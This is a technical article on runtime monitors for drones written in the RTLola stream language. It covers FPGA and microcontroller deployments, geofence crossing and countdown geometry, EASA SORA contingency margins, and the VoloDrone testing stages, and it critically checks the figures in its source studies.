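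The mission was reconnaissance inside a twelve-sided geofence, the boundary of the area in which the aircraft may fly. RTLola's tools translated the specifications into VHDL, a language for describing circuits, and then into a configuration for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can change after manufacture. An FPGA can compute independent streams at the same time, whereas a single processor core has to compute them one after another. A chip made for one fixed specification would be faster still, but far more expensive during development because the specification keeps changing.

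The team connected the board to the aircraft's logger, which already collected data from all the position sensors and the aircraft's own estimate of its position. The aircraft read its sensors up to 100 times a second. The logger sent the monitor a copy of the data, and Baumeister and colleagues consider the extra load insignificant because the logger had capacity to spare. The monitor could also have read the data directly from the buses that lead to the logger, without any component having to send it a copy.

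The mission specification has three parts. One checks the geofence, one checks whether the GPS readings are plausible, and one compares GPS with the accelerometer. The team translated each part separately for the same type of board. The third-to-last column in this table is a recalculation based on the board's total of 53,200 look-up tables, the small cells that perform the logic.

| Specification | Flip-flops | Look-up tables | Reported share | Share of 53,200 | Idle power | Peak power |
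|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | 2,853 | 26,181 | 71% | 49% | 0.149 W | 1.871 W |
| Sensor validation | 4,792 | 34,630 | 67% | 65% | 0.156 W | 2.085 W |
| Cross-check | 3,441 | 23,261 | 46% | 44% | 0.150 W | 1.911 W |

A flip-flop stores one bit, so even the largest of the three monitors needs only 599 bytes of memory. None draws more than about 2.1 W. By the paper's figures, Raspberry Pi computers draw between 1.1 and 2.7 W when idle and between 2.1 and 6.4 W under full load. The monitors draw much less power than a Pi when idle, but at their peak they draw about as much as the lowest-power Pi under full load.

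The paper's figures for look-up tables contradict each other. They show the geofence monitor using fewer look-up tables than the sensor validation but a larger share of those on the same board. FPGA Developer lists 53,200 look-up tables and 106,400 flip-flops for the board, and Xilinx's *Zynq-7000 SoC Data Sheet* (2018) gives the same numbers for the chip. With these totals, the paper's flip-flop percentages are roughly right, but none of its three look-up table percentages matches the corresponding count. The text also describes the sensor validation as needing the fewest look-up tables, although the paper's table lists it as using the most. The preprint and the published version contain the same figures, so a reader cannot tell whether the counts or the percentages are wrong.

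On either reading, each monitor fits on the board by itself, but the three together, as translated here, need 84,072 look-up tables, which is more than the board has. Unless combining them saved more than a third of that total, the aircraft would need a larger chip or several boards to check the whole mission specification at once.

Engineers also cannot judge the size of the circuit from the length of the specification. When Baumeister and colleagues varied the number of sides of the geofence, the translation tool produced a smaller but slower circuit for four sides than for three. They had to run the tool to learn the circuit's size and speed, but they could do so before the flight.

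### How far non-interference goes

A separate chip makes it much easier to argue that the monitor cannot disturb the flight software. The two share no processor time or memory, so the controller keeps its full computing time even if the monitor is slow, gets stuck or contains a mistake. The conclusion follows from the hardware layout and holds for any specification that fits on the FPGA. On the 2017 test rig, the team could only measure the monitor's influence, and the result held for the missions they had simulated.

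It does not cover how the data reach the monitor. A logger that is already busy might start to drop or delay data if it also had to supply a monitor, and the overhead was negligible here only because this logger was not busy. The board also needs electricity, so Baumeister and colleagues want to know its peak consumption before take-off and rule out a sudden voltage drop.

The separation also ends as soon as the aircraft acts on an alarm. If a trigger starts an emergency landing because of a faulty GPS reading, the monitor has disturbed the flight, however well its chip is isolated. Baumeister and colleagues claim "formal guarantees on the non-interference of the monitor" in their abstract, but their formal analysis concerns whether the monitor has enough memory, power and time to run. The rest of their case for non-interference is a good engineering argument, but it doesn't cover how often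 the monitor will be wrong.

### Twelve crossings in a replayed flight

The team got these results by replaying log files at their original speed. A computer identical to the one on the aircraft read the recorded sensor values, carried out its control computations and sent data to the logger and the monitor, so the monitor received its input as it would in flight. At the time of publication, superARTIS had clearance to fly with the monitor and DLR had scheduled a flight test.

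The set-up was open-loop, so the monitor could not influence the system. Baumeister and colleagues argue that this makes a replay more realistic than a simulation, because the sensor errors are real. That is true for detection, but a replay cannot show whether a response to an alarm, by the aircraft or by a pilot, would have worked.

The helicopter's recorded path crossed the geofence twelve times, and the monitor detected all twelve crossings. However, both the path and the monitor's input depend on the aircraft's estimate of its position. The team names errors in that estimate as one possible reason for the crossings, so the helicopter may actually have left the area less often, or at other points.

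For a second recording, the team pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed backyard while its GPS receiver measured its speed. The walls reflected the satellite signals, and the measured speed was off by up to 1.5 m/s. When replayed, this recording produced 113 violations from the checks on GPS alone and another 36 from the comparison with the accelerometer.

The 149 messages are a good result for an engineer looking for a sensor fault, but a remote pilot would see the same fault announced 149 times. Many of the messages had a common cause, such as too few satellites in view, and the pilot would need to know that cause rather than read the list. The specification already contains a partial remedy, a trigger that fires when satellite reception gets worse and does not fire again while reception stays bad.

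### A verdict that waits for the next event

The connection at the logger also affects when the monitor can send a message. If a trigger depends on incoming data, the monitor evaluates it when the data arrive and sends the result straight back. The monitor evaluates a fixed-frequency trigger on its own clock, so it may detect a violation when no data are arriving. In this set-up, it can report the violation only in reply to the next incoming event. If it detects a violation at 12.000 seconds and the next event arrives at 12.007, the aircraft receives the report at 12.007.

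With 100 events a second, the wait is at most 10 milliseconds, which is small compared with the time the check itself takes to detect a fault. One of the triggers, which the monitor evaluates once a second, fires if fewer than ten GPS readings arrived in the last three seconds. If the receiver normally delivers 20 readings a second, as on the 2017 test rig, and then fails, the count falls below ten after about 2.5 seconds. The trigger fires at the next evaluation, up to a second later.

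The wait becomes a problem if events stop altogether. When only the GPS receiver fails, accelerometer readings keep arriving, and the monitor can send its alarms in reply. If the logger fails, every count in the monitor drops to zero and the triggers fire on schedule, but the monitor has no further event to reply to. Periodic triggers exist to detect when a system stops sending data, yet nobody would receive their alarms if all the data stopped. The engineer could avoid this by giving the monitor its own connection for alarms.

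### One chip for flying and monitoring

A separate board for the monitor is not an option on small drones. Five years after the superARTIS study, Baumeister, Bhaduri and colleagues put RTLola monitors on the Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, in *Tiny Drone, Tiny Resources*. The Crazyflie weighs 29 g and should carry no more than 15 g. Its main microcontroller has 192 kilobytes of working memory (RAM) and one megabyte of flash memory for programs, according to Bitcraze's *Crazyflie 2.1+* page. (The study gives 92 kilobytes of RAM, probably a misprint.) The flight controller and the monitor share this memory.

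The team translated three specifications into C. The first checks that the drone passes a series of waypoints in order. The second places an imaginary tube around the planned path, sends a warning if the drone leaves it, and starts countermeasures after 25 seconds outside. The third sets a geofence and makes the drone land immediately after a breach.

Each specification exists in two forms. The compact form uses parameterized streams, with one definition for all waypoints, path segments or sides of the fence. The unrolled form repeats the definition for each of them, as programmers for such chips previously had to do. In each cell of this table, the compact form comes first:

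| Specification | Lines | Flash | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | 92 / 483 | 32.1 / 50.8 KB | 0.6 / 1.0 KB |
| Tube | 111 / 344 | 33.6 / 47.0 KB | 3.6 / 1.2 KB |
| Waypoints | 37 / 100 | 13.8 / 21.2 KB | 0.3 / 0.4 KB |

The compact form is always shorter and needs about a third less flash. It usually saves some RAM too, but for the tube it needs three times as much as the unrolled form. Baumeister and colleagues report this exception in their evaluation but leave it out of their conclusion that compact specifications need less flash and RAM. For the tube, the compact form saves 13.4 kilobytes of flash and uses 2.4 more kilobytes of RAM, and they consider the flash saving clearly more important. But the chip has about five times as much flash as RAM, so each amount is about 1.3% of the memory available. They do not explain why the tube needs more RAM in compact form. One possible cause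 is that every stream instance for the tube has to store the six coordinates that identify its segment.

Shorter specifications are also easier to check, which may be the better argument for them. In the printed unrolled version of the waypoint specification, a waypoint counts as reached when the drone is less than 25 units away, but all ten waypoints are within 6 units of each other. If a drone hovered at the first one, all ten would count as reached within a few position updates, and the monitor would report "All Waypoints reached successfully". The coordinates may be placeholders, but the mistake is easy to miss in a hundred lines of near-identical code.

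### What a limit on instances costs

The Crazyflie cannot run parameterized streams with an unlimited number of instances, because the generated code reserves all its memory in advance and cannot allocate more during the flight. Baumeister and colleagues therefore let the engineer set a maximum for each stream, written `#[bounded="10"]` for ten instances. Nₛ, the number of instances in Schwenger's memory formula, is then 10, and the total memory is small again.

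If an eleventh instance has to start, the monitor evicts one of the ten. The paper does not discuss the consequences, which depend on the specification. If the evicted instance represents a segment of the tube, a drone that follows that segment correctly may appear to be off course, and countermeasures begin after 25 seconds. If it represents a waypoint that the drone has not reached, the monitor may report the mission as complete. In the earlier example of a drone that monitors surrounding traffic, the evicted instance could belong to an aircraft that is about to collide with the drone.

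For the three Crazyflie specifications, the engineer can avoid all this by setting the maximum high enough that the monitor never evicts anything, because the number of waypoints, segments and sides of the fence is known before take-off. Nobody can know the amount of traffic in advance, so a traffic monitor should at least evict the most distant aircraft first and notify the remote pilot that it has stopped tracking some of them. Otherwise, the limit keeps the program from crashing but can cause the monitor to miss an alert, and the pilot has no way of noticing.

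The team flew the Crazyflie with its monitors on an autonomous waypoint mission inside a net. In the flight they show, the drone strayed visibly from its planned path. They do not report how many alerts the monitors raised or whether the flight controller kept its timing. When a monitor shares a processor with the controller, timing is at least as important as memory. The 2017 study did measure timing, despite the weakness of its averages.

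Another drawback of a shared chip is that if the microcontroller stops, the flight controller and the monitor stop together, and nothing on the drone can alert the person on the ground. A separate board like the one on superARTIS would keep running, but it would need a link to the ground that does not depend on the failed computer. A simple precaution for both designs is to have the monitor send a short message every second, even when it has found nothing wrong, so that the ground station can alert the remote pilot when the messages stop.

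## Geofences: warning before the aircraft leaves its permitted area

The geofence monitors on DLR's helicopter and on the Crazyflie react only after the aircraft has crossed the boundary. An automatic landing can start at that point, but a remote pilot who must keep the aircraft inside needs a warning before it crosses. How early the warning must come depends on the aircraft, the pilot, and the margins that aviation rules require around the planned flight.

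### The specific category

European law sorts drone operations into three categories. The open category covers small drones that stay within the pilot's sight, and requires no authorisation. The certified category, which includes carrying people, has requirements close to those for crewed aircraft. The specific category lies between the two and can include delivering cargo beyond the pilot's sight. An organisation generally needs an authorisation to fly in this category, and must assess the risk of the whole operation, not just of the aircraft. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the assessment must cover the population density along the route and the exact airspace, including any extra airspace for contingency procedures.

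Operators usually assess the risk of their flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), unless the flights fit a standard scenario or a ready-made assessment. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, published version 2.5. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, adapted it to European operations, and its September 2025 edition is now in force.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) describes a ten-step risk assessment. The organisation first documents the planned operation. It then grades the danger to people on the ground from 1 to 10, using the drone's size, top speed and the population density. A drone 3 m across that can fly at 35 m/s gets a 3 over land with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre, and a 6 over a suburb with just under 5,000. A parachute can lower the grade by one or two.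 If the final grade is above 7, the operation no longer belongs in the specific category. The organisation grades the risk of a mid-air collision separately. The two grades produce a level from I to VI, which determines how strictly the organisation must show that it meets 17 safety objectives, from maintenance to crew training. The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

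Another step concerns containment, which means keeping a stray drone away from the surrounding land. The organisation considers the area within the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. The requirements are stricter for larger drones and when more people live in that area.

### Two boundaries

SORA divides the area of a flight into three zones, one inside the other:

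| Zone | Purpose | What the rules require there |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | normal flight, including all planned manoeuvres | standard procedures |
| Contingency volume | a margin around the flight geography | a contingency procedure that brings the aircraft back or lands it safely |
| Ground risk buffer | a strip of ground around the contingency volume | an emergency procedure; the flight should end before the aircraft passes the outer edge |

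The flight geography and the contingency volume together form the operational volume. Under SORA, an aircraft that leaves this volume counts as out of control, even if it still responds to every command.

Both procedures start at a boundary, so a person or a device has to compare the aircraft's position with both boundaries throughout the flight. EASA mostly doesn't specify which. The crew may carry out an emergency procedure with support from automation, or automation may carry it out with support from the crew. But an organisation that claims the highest credit for a parachute must make it open automatically. EASA explains that automatic opening may be necessary when reaction time is critical or when nobody on the ground can tell that the parachute is needed. The guidance also allows for highly automated operations in which the remote pilot cannot intervene.

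EASA's sample calculation for the width of the contingency volume shows how much time it expects a person to need:

S = S_GNSS + S_pos + S_map + v · t_R + S_man

The first three terms allow for errors in satellite positioning, in holding position and in the map. The product v · t_R is the distance the aircraft covers before anyone reacts, and S_man is the distance it needs to stop or turn around. For a multirotor flying at 10 m/s, the terms are 3, 3, 1, 10 and 5.1 m, a total of 22.1 m. A fixed-wing aircraft at 30 m/s needs 195.9 m, mostly for the turn.

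In both cases, the reaction time t_R is one second when a person starts the response, and EASA notes that an automatic geofence may be faster. One second is plausible for a pilot who is watching the drone with both hands on the controls, but very short for someone who relies on a screen and a radio link. Organisations may replace EASA's assumptions with their own values if they have evidence, but they can apply the formula without noticing that one second is too short.

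The ground risk buffer depends far more on how the flight ends. In another of EASA's examples, the same fixed-wing aircraft glides almost 3 kilometres if the emergency procedure only cuts the engine. If the procedure also sets the control surfaces so that the aircraft cannot glide, a buffer of 151 metres is enough.

### Testing each movement against each side

Schirmer represents the geofence as a polygon on a flat map and checks the altitude separately. Whenever a new position arrives, the monitor connects it to the previous one with a straight line and tests whether that line crosses a side of the polygon.

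Suppose the aircraft moves from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂). The line through the two points is y = m_t · x + b_t, where

m_t = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁) and b_t = y₁ − m_t · x₁

Each side of the fence lies on a line y = m_p · x + b_p, whose slope and intercept the engineer can compute before take-off. The two lines meet at

i_x = (b_t − b_p) / (m_p − m_t) and i_y = m_p · i_x + b_p

The aircraft has crossed a side of the geofence only if its line of flight meets the line through that side at a point ahead of the aircraft's previous position, no further away than the aircraft has just flown, and between the two ends of the side. A meeting point alone is not enough, because lines that are not parallel always meet somewhere.

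For example, an aircraft flies from (90, 40) to (102, 46), in metres, and one side of the fence runs from (80, 80) to (110, 20). The aircraft's line has slope 0.5 and intercept −5, and the fence's has slope −2 and intercept 240. The two lines meet at i_x = −245 / −2.5 = 98 and i_y = 44. This point is ahead of (90, 40) and 8.9 m from it, which is less than the 13.4 m the aircraft has flown. It also lies between the ends of the side, since 98 is between 80 and 110. All three conditions hold, so the trigger fires.

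The dissertation's printed version of the first condition has the wrong sign. It computes the aircraft's movement as old position minus new, but the direction to the meeting point as meeting point minus old position, and requires the signs to match. The condition therefore accepts only points behind the aircraft. In steady, straight flight, this monitor would report a breach one position late, when the fence is just behind the aircraft. It would also raise a false alarm if the aircraft turned round just short of the fence. The error may exist only in print, but a delay of one position would be hard to notice in a test if positions arrive many times a second. The third condition has a smaller gap. It excludes the end points of each side, so a path exactly through a corner counts as crossing neither of the sides that meet there.

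Vertical lines need separate treatment because they have no slope, and parallel lines because they have no single meeting point. Schirmer found that these cases make the RTLola specification much longer and harder to read.

He chose the method for its simplicity, but it also works with a polygon of any shape and a boundary that changes during the flight. The calculation for each side is independent of the others, so an FPGA like the one Baumeister and colleagues used for the helicopter can test all sides at once. Because the method checks the aircraft's movement instead of its position, it also catches an aircraft that cuts across a forbidden corner between two readings, even though both readings are inside the fence. However, the aircraft has to be inside the fence when the monitor starts, because one that is already outside can fly away without crossing the boundary, and the monitor would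 miss it.

### From a crossing to a countdown

The same geometry can produce a warning. Schirmer points out that the distances, combined with the aircraft's speed, give an estimate of how far away a breach is and how soon it could happen. He considers this estimate important for the people on the ground, especially where a drone traffic management service controls the airspace. He cites a separate publication for the flight test of this extension.

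In its simplest form, the monitor starts from the newest position and drops the condition that the aircraft must already have flown far enough. The remaining meeting points show where the aircraft would cross the fence if it kept its course. If d is the distance to the nearest of them and v the speed over the ground, the time to a breach is

T = d / v

Ten seconds before the movement in the example, the aircraft was at (−30, −20), on the same course and at the same speed of 13.4 m/s. The fence was 143.1 m away, so T was 10.7 seconds. A trigger on T < 10 would have fired within a second.

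The estimate assumes that the aircraft keeps flying straight, so it can change abruptly when the aircraft turns. If an aircraft flies at 15 m/s parallel to a long side of the fence, 20 m away from it, its course never meets that side. If a gust or a fault turns it straight towards the fence, T drops to 1.3 seconds. The engineer could use the shortest distance to the fence instead of the distance along the course. That gives 1.3 seconds from the start, but it also keeps the warning on for as long as the aircraft flies along the fence, which the mission may require it to do. Comparing the course with the planned route would help to distinguish planned flight along the fence from an unplanned turn towards it. Errors in the measured position affect both estimates.

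### FencyCreator and the simulated breaches

Schirmer's geofence work belongs to ALAADy, a DLR project on automated cargo aircraft that carry up to a tonne at low altitude over thinly populated land. RTLola monitors the geofence, the flight path, the aircraft's stability and the connection to the ground. If something goes wrong, either a safety pilot takes over or the system ends the flight. This design is a form of run-time assurance, and the industry standard for such designs, ASTM F3269-21, includes the ALAADy architecture in an appendix.

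An organisation applying for an authorisation submits a map file of its flight area. Schirmer's tool FencyCreator reads this file, lets the engineer set the buffers and limits such as the maximum speed, and generates the RTLola specification. The monitor therefore checks the boundaries the authority has seen, and nobody has to copy coordinates by hand when the area changes. The tool can also generate a tube around the planned route.

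FencyCreator also checks whether the buffers leave enough room to fly. A slow response requires a wider margin, which reduces the area in which the aircraft can work. In one example, buffers of 150 and 170 m leave a usable area. Widening the larger buffer to 250 m splits the area in two at a narrow point, leaving no route from the start to the final waypoint. (The dissertation's text and captions are inconsistent about which is the contingency buffer and which is the risk buffer.)

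Schirmer tested the geofence in simulation because deliberately ending real flights is expensive. He refers to an earlier publication for a flight test on an FPGA. In the simulation, three types of aircraft flew into the same point of the fence while turning left, turning right or flying straight. They flew at heights of 60, 100 or 140 m, with no wind or with winds of 2.6, 6.3 or 12.4 m/s that pushed them towards the fence. The monitor ended the flight when the aircraft crossed the fence. Two fixed-wing designs opened a parachute and had a buffer of 400 m. The third aircraft, a gyrocopter with a freely turning rotor, cut its engine and set its controls to spiral slowly to the ground. Its buffer was 1,200 m.

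Both parachute designs stayed well within their buffer in every run, and neither the wind nor the turns made much difference. The gyrocopter left its buffer in some of the runs with the strongest wind, especially when it was flying straight at the fence, because the wind kept it from settling into its spiral. The alarm was correct and immediate, but the response that followed needed more room than the engineers had planned. Schirmer suggests a larger buffer or, if there is no room, a ban on flying in strong wind or a lower speed limit. Simulation can reveal such problems without putting people at risk, but the result depends on how well it models the real aircraft. Schirmer notes that the simulation software has no formal qualification, so engineers would have to verify the results by hand.

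### A flight past ten waypoints

Schirmer tested the flight-path monitor on a real drone. For each segment of the planned route, the monitor computes the distance from the drone to the nearest point on the segment, which may be an endpoint. The drone is inside the tube if the smallest of these distances is no larger than the tube's radius. A separate timer checks the drone's progress by counting the seconds until the drone comes close enough to the next waypoint, then restarts from zero.

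The drone had to pass ten waypoints in order. The tube had a radius of 10 m, and the time limit was 30 seconds. A waypoint counted as reached when the drone came within 5 m of it. The drone started outside the tube, entered it, and stayed inside until the end of the mission, when it left to fly home. The timer showed that the drone took too long to reach waypoint 4 and never came within 5 m of waypoint 9, the last one.

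A monitor that checked only the tube would have missed both, because the drone can hover for an hour, or pass every waypoint at a distance of 7 m, without leaving the tube. The missed waypoint is harder to interpret, because EASA's sample calculation allows 3 m for satellite position errors alone, and the waypoint's radius is only 5 m. In the simplified specification that Schirmer prints, the trigger also fires every second after the limit has passed, so at waypoint 9 it would have kept sending the same message during the flight home.

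Schirmer concludes that the monitor reliably reported both progress and deviations. But in this one flight, the drone never strayed from the tube during its mission, which is good evidence that the monitor avoids false alarms but weaker evidence that it detects deviations. Schirmer does not describe what a pilot did with the messages. Nothing in this mission required a quick decision, whereas an aircraft approaching a geofence does.

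### The time a person needs

The following example is illustrative, and its figures do not come from a real aircraft. An aircraft flies at 15 m/s straight towards the boundary and can brake at 3 m/s². The monitor takes 1 second to detect the danger. The radio link takes another second in total, for the warning on its way down and the command on its way up. The remote pilot takes 5 seconds to notice the warning, understand it and act. The aircraft therefore keeps its speed for 7 seconds before it starts to brake, and the distance it needs is

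v · t + v² / (2a) = 15 · 7 + 15² / (2 · 3) = 105 + 37.5 = 142.5 m

If the aircraft brakes automatically 1 second after the danger arises, it needs 15 + 37.5 = 52.5 m. This is 90 m less than when a pilot has to respond, because the aircraft doesn't travel for the extra six seconds taken by the link and the pilot. If the pilot takes 20 seconds instead of 5, for example because the display shows something else, the aircraft needs 367.5 m.

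The distances also change with speed:

| Speed | Distance with a pilot | Time to the boundary at the warning | Distance with automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 39 m | 7.8 s | 9 m |
| 15 m/s | 142.5 m | 9.5 s | 52.5 m |
| 25 m/s | 279 m | 11.2 s | 129 m |

A warning at a fixed distance from the fence would be too early for a slow aircraft and too late for a fast one. A warning at a fixed time before the breach works better, because the time needed rises by only about 3.4 seconds as speed increases from 5 to 25 m/s. The most accurate trigger compares the remaining distance with the distance given by the formula, which takes one more line in a stream specification.

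At these distances, a pilot can do little with a warning that comes at the edge of the flight geography. For a multirotor at 15 m/s, EASA's sample calculation gives a contingency volume 33.5 m wide, which the aircraft crosses in 2.2 seconds. If the link takes half a second in each direction, the warning appears on the pilot's screen after 1.5 seconds. That leaves 0.7 seconds to respond, less than the command needs to take effect. Even if the multirotor brakes as hard as EASA assumes, more than three times as hard as the aircraft in the example, the pilot would need 116.5 m. Either the contingency volume has to be several times wider, or the warning has to come while the aircraft is still in the flight geography and flying as permitted.

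The second option produces false alarms. If the aircraft surveys a field in parallel lines and turns 60 m before the boundary, a warning at 142.5 m would sound on every line, even though the aircraft always turns as planned. Automatic braking at 52.5 m would never start. The engineer can reduce the false alarms by including the planned turns in the specification or by making the aircraft slow down near the boundary. At 5 m/s, the pilot's warning would be set at 39 m, and the aircraft would turn before getting that close.

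An aircraft can also have both a warning for the pilot and automatic braking as a backstop. The warning distance of 142.5 m and the automatic braking distance of 52.5 m are then too close together. In either case, the aircraft starts to brake 37.5 m before the boundary, so if the pilot takes all 5 seconds to respond, the command arrives just as automatic braking begins. The pilot needs time to act first, either to turn the aircraft instead of stopping it or to prevent automatic braking when the reported position is obviously wrong. Giving the pilot a head start of three seconds moves the warning to 187.5 m, or 12.5 seconds before the boundary.

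## The VoloDrone: a monitor that reports to the remote pilot

The geofence countdown was flight-tested on the VoloDrone, an electric cargo multirotor from the German manufacturer Volocopter with a range of 40 km and a payload of up to 200 kg. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the three-year project behind the test. Its seven authors come from CISPA, DLR and Volocopter. According to Finkbeiner, the project was called VoloStream and began in 2020.

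Work on DLR's helicopter had already shown that RTLola can express useful checks and that the monitors fit on an aircraft. Volocopter was a startup whose hardware and software often changed, and the project's goal was to find a way to keep using the same monitors throughout development.

### Four stages of testing

Volocopter planned to carry passengers and cargo over cities, where a crash can kill people on the ground as well as on board. The target, according to Baumeister and colleagues, is therefore the safety level of airliners, one failure in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years of flying, so no test programme can demonstrate it directly, and much of the evidence has to come from how engineers develop the aircraft. Volocopter follows ARP4754b, a standard from the engineering association SAE that requires the concept of operation, the requirements, the design and the finished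 product to agree with each other. Engineers also have to test each new component in several environments, each closer to real operation than the last.

A monitor can help with these tests by checking the other components. But it is also a safety-critical component, so it has to go through the same stages:

| Stage | Where the data come from | What the stage tests |
|---|---|---|
| Log files | recordings, usually as tables in CSV format | whether the monitor gives the right verdict on traces that satisfy or violate the specification |
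| Software in the loop | a Matlab simulation or a simplified replay of log files | behaviour over time, most of which does not show up earlier |
| Hardware in the loop | simulated data or recorded flights, replayed on the aircraft's own hardware | timing on a computer with limited resources |
| Flight test | the VoloDrone in flight | the combined effects of the aircraft, the ground system and the environment |

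For most of this process, it is engineers who use the monitor's output. While they debug a component, the monitor can read the component's internal state. When they validate a finished component, the monitor reads only the component's inputs and outputs, and the resulting report can serve as evidence for an aviation authority. Before a flight, the monitor checks that the necessary components work, and afterwards it searches the recording for irregularities that nobody noticed at the time. The remote pilot benefits directly only when the monitor runs during the flight and sends its results to the ground station.

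### What stays the same and what changes

The project's main finding is that the specification can stay the same from one stage to the next, while the connection between the monitor and its surroundings has to change every time. For example, the monitor reads rows of a table in the log-file stage but communicates through a custom network protocol in a test flight. If the specification had to handle these formats, engineers would have to edit it at every stage, and their earlier tests would no longer apply to the edited version. Baumeister and colleagues therefore require that the specification not change after the log-file stage.

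They put a layer of translation on each side of the monitor:

aircraft or test data → event conversion → monitor → verdict conversion → log, test report or ground station

Event conversion fetches the next event from a file or a network connection and picks out the values that the specification needs. At the start, the software compares the specification's input streams with the available data and reports an error if any stream has no match. It then records the position of each value within an incoming event so that it does not have to search for the value again. Verdict conversion turns the monitor's output into a format that the receiver can use and sends it.

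An engineer who wants to connect a GPS receiver only has to describe its data as a structure called `GPS` with the fields `lat` and `lon`. The framework generates the translation and supplies the values to input streams named `GPS_lat` and `GPS_lon`. This helps a company because the people who maintain the connection are usually not monitoring experts. For the VoloDrone, the framework's existing code for reading files and network protocols was enough at every stage.

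Other monitoring tools already had some similar features. TeSSLa has keywords for receiving and sending data in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common software platform for robots, and the R2U2 framework accepts data structures like those of the C language. Schirmer later wrote an adapter that connects RTLola monitors to ROS. It looks up which data the running system publishes and generates the connection from that list. This saves a lot of work on a drone with the PX4 autopilot, which publishes more than 50 kinds of message.

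The check at the start detects missing data but not data with a different meaning. Suppose a specification limits the altitude to 300 m, and the log files contain metres but the live connection delivers feet. The check passes because every input stream has a match, but the monitor raises its alarm at 300 feet, or 91 m. A similar error could occur if one source measured altitude from sea level and the other from the ground. So engineers can keep the same specification when they move to a new stage, but they have to test each new conversion as carefully as they tested the specification.

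The specification must not change after the log-file stage, but most behaviour over time becomes visible only in simulation. If the simulation reveals a mistake in the specification, the engineers have to correct it and go back to the log files. Baumeister and colleagues made this less likely by refining their requirements on log files before they connected the monitors to anything else. They say that separating the stages let them react quickly to changes in the aircraft. This is plausible, but it rests on the experience of one project, and they do not report how often a specification changed later or how much work the separation saved.

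### Detecting the flight phase

One of the five specifications determines which phase of flight the drone is in. In outline, and with simpler names, part of it looks like this:

```
input speed: Int64
input rotor: UInt8
output speed_1 eval when rotor == 1 with abs(speed)
output speed_2 eval when rotor == 2 with abs(speed)
...
output turning := avg(speed_1.hold(or: 0), speed_2.hold(or: 0), ...) > min_speed
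output rotors_on @1s := turning.aggregate(over: 1s, using: avg, or: 0.0) > min_share
...
output phase_1 := !take_off && !landed && rotors_on && !flight_speed
```

The speeds of all rotors arrive in a single input stream, `speed`, and `rotor` identifies the rotor each speed belongs to. The specification gives each rotor its own stream, then averages the latest speeds and compares the average with a threshold. Other sensors provide similar yes-or-no values, and a simple state machine uses them to decide which phase applies, if any. The phase in the last line appears to be the one in which the rotors are turning but not yet fast enough for flight.

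The sensors deliver data at different rates, so their yes-or-no values change at different moments. The specification puts these values on a common clock. Once a second, `rotors_on` computes the fraction of the past second's checks that were true (0.8 if 40 of 50 were) and compares it with another threshold.

As with the altitude average, the smoothing causes a delay. If the share has to exceed one half, `rotors_on` becomes true between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the rotors pass their threshold, depending on when in the second they pass it. The common clock can also make two nearly simultaneous changes look further apart. Suppose one condition becomes true at 10.3 seconds and another at 10.6. At 11 seconds, the first has been true for 70% of the past second and the other for only 40%, so the monitor registers the first change at 11 seconds and the other at 12. Between those times, the values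 may not fit any phase.

The average across rotors also changes little when a single rotor fails. On an aircraft with 18 rotors at 2,000 revolutions per minute, a stopped rotor lowers the average by about 6%, to 1,889. This helps in identifying the phase, which has not changed, but another check has to report the stopped rotor. If a rotor's sensor stops sending readings, `hold` keeps its last reported speed in the average indefinitely.

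Baumeister and colleagues first ran this monitor on recordings of test flights, where it divided each flight into phases and flagged moments with no clear phase for engineers. In simulation and on the aircraft's hardware, they tested how it handled data arriving at different times. For the flight test, they connected it to the ground station to check whether it always detected a phase. An engineer has time to investigate a moment without a phase, but a remote pilot would find the same message hard to act on, because it could mean that the drone is behaving strangely or only that it is changing phases.

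### A watchdog for the remote control

The drone's remote-control system receives flight commands from several sources and selects which ones the aircraft should follow. Volocopter gave a list of requirements to the outside company that developed the system. The project translated these requirements into RTLola to check whether the system met them.

The system contains several remote-control computers, so that one can fail without the others, and the monitor checks each computer separately. One requirement is that the sequence number of its messages goes up by one each time:

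```
output valid_seq_number := seq_number = seq_number.offset(by: -1, or: -1) + 1
```

If the numbers 5, 6 and 8 arrive, the result is false at 8 because message 7 is missing. The default of −1 means the first number has to be 0, so the first result is false if the monitor starts in the middle of a transmission. The result would also be false when a counter returns to 0 after reaching its highest value.

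A more demanding requirement concerns the switch to a backup. If a computer loses its connection to the main controller, it has 200 milliseconds to switch to the secondary one:

```
output main_fallback_valid_dyn
    spawn when lost_connection_to_master
    eval @200ms with false
    close when switch_to_secondary || both_rc_disconnected

output main_fallback_valid @true := main_fallback_valid_dyn.hold(or: true)
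```

The spawn clause creates an instance of the first stream when the connection fails. The eval clause gives the stream the value false every 200 milliseconds, counting from the moment of creation, so the first false comes exactly at the deadline. The close clause deletes the instance when the computer switches, or when both controllers are disconnected and there is nothing left to switch to. If this happens before the deadline, the stream never produces a value. (The clause needs "or" here. With "and", a correct switch would not stop the timer.)

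The second stream makes the result available at all times. It is true by default and becomes false only while an instance exists that has missed its deadline:

| Time since the connection failed | Computer switches after 120 ms | Computer switches after 350 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | the monitor creates the instance | the monitor creates the instance |
| 120 ms | the monitor deletes the instance | no change |
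| 200 ms | no violation | the value becomes false |
| 350 ms | no violation | the monitor deletes the instance, and the value returns to true |

Like the landing rule, the deadline pattern in the tutorial by Baumeister and colleagues tests its condition only at the deadline. The remote-control version instead cancels the timer as soon as the computer switches, so it would accept a computer that switched after 120 milliseconds and switched back before 200.

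In the right-hand column, the late switch makes the value false for only 150 milliseconds. An engineer can easily find this in a recording, but a pilot looking at an indicator of the current value would miss it. An alert for the pilot would have to stay on the screen until someone acknowledged it.

The main connection might also fail and return after 100 milliseconds, in which case the computer may sensibly stay with the main controller. The close clause does not cover this case, so the monitor would report a violation at 200 milliseconds unless the definition of a lost connection excludes such short dropouts. Whether that report would be correct depends on how the requirement is worded.

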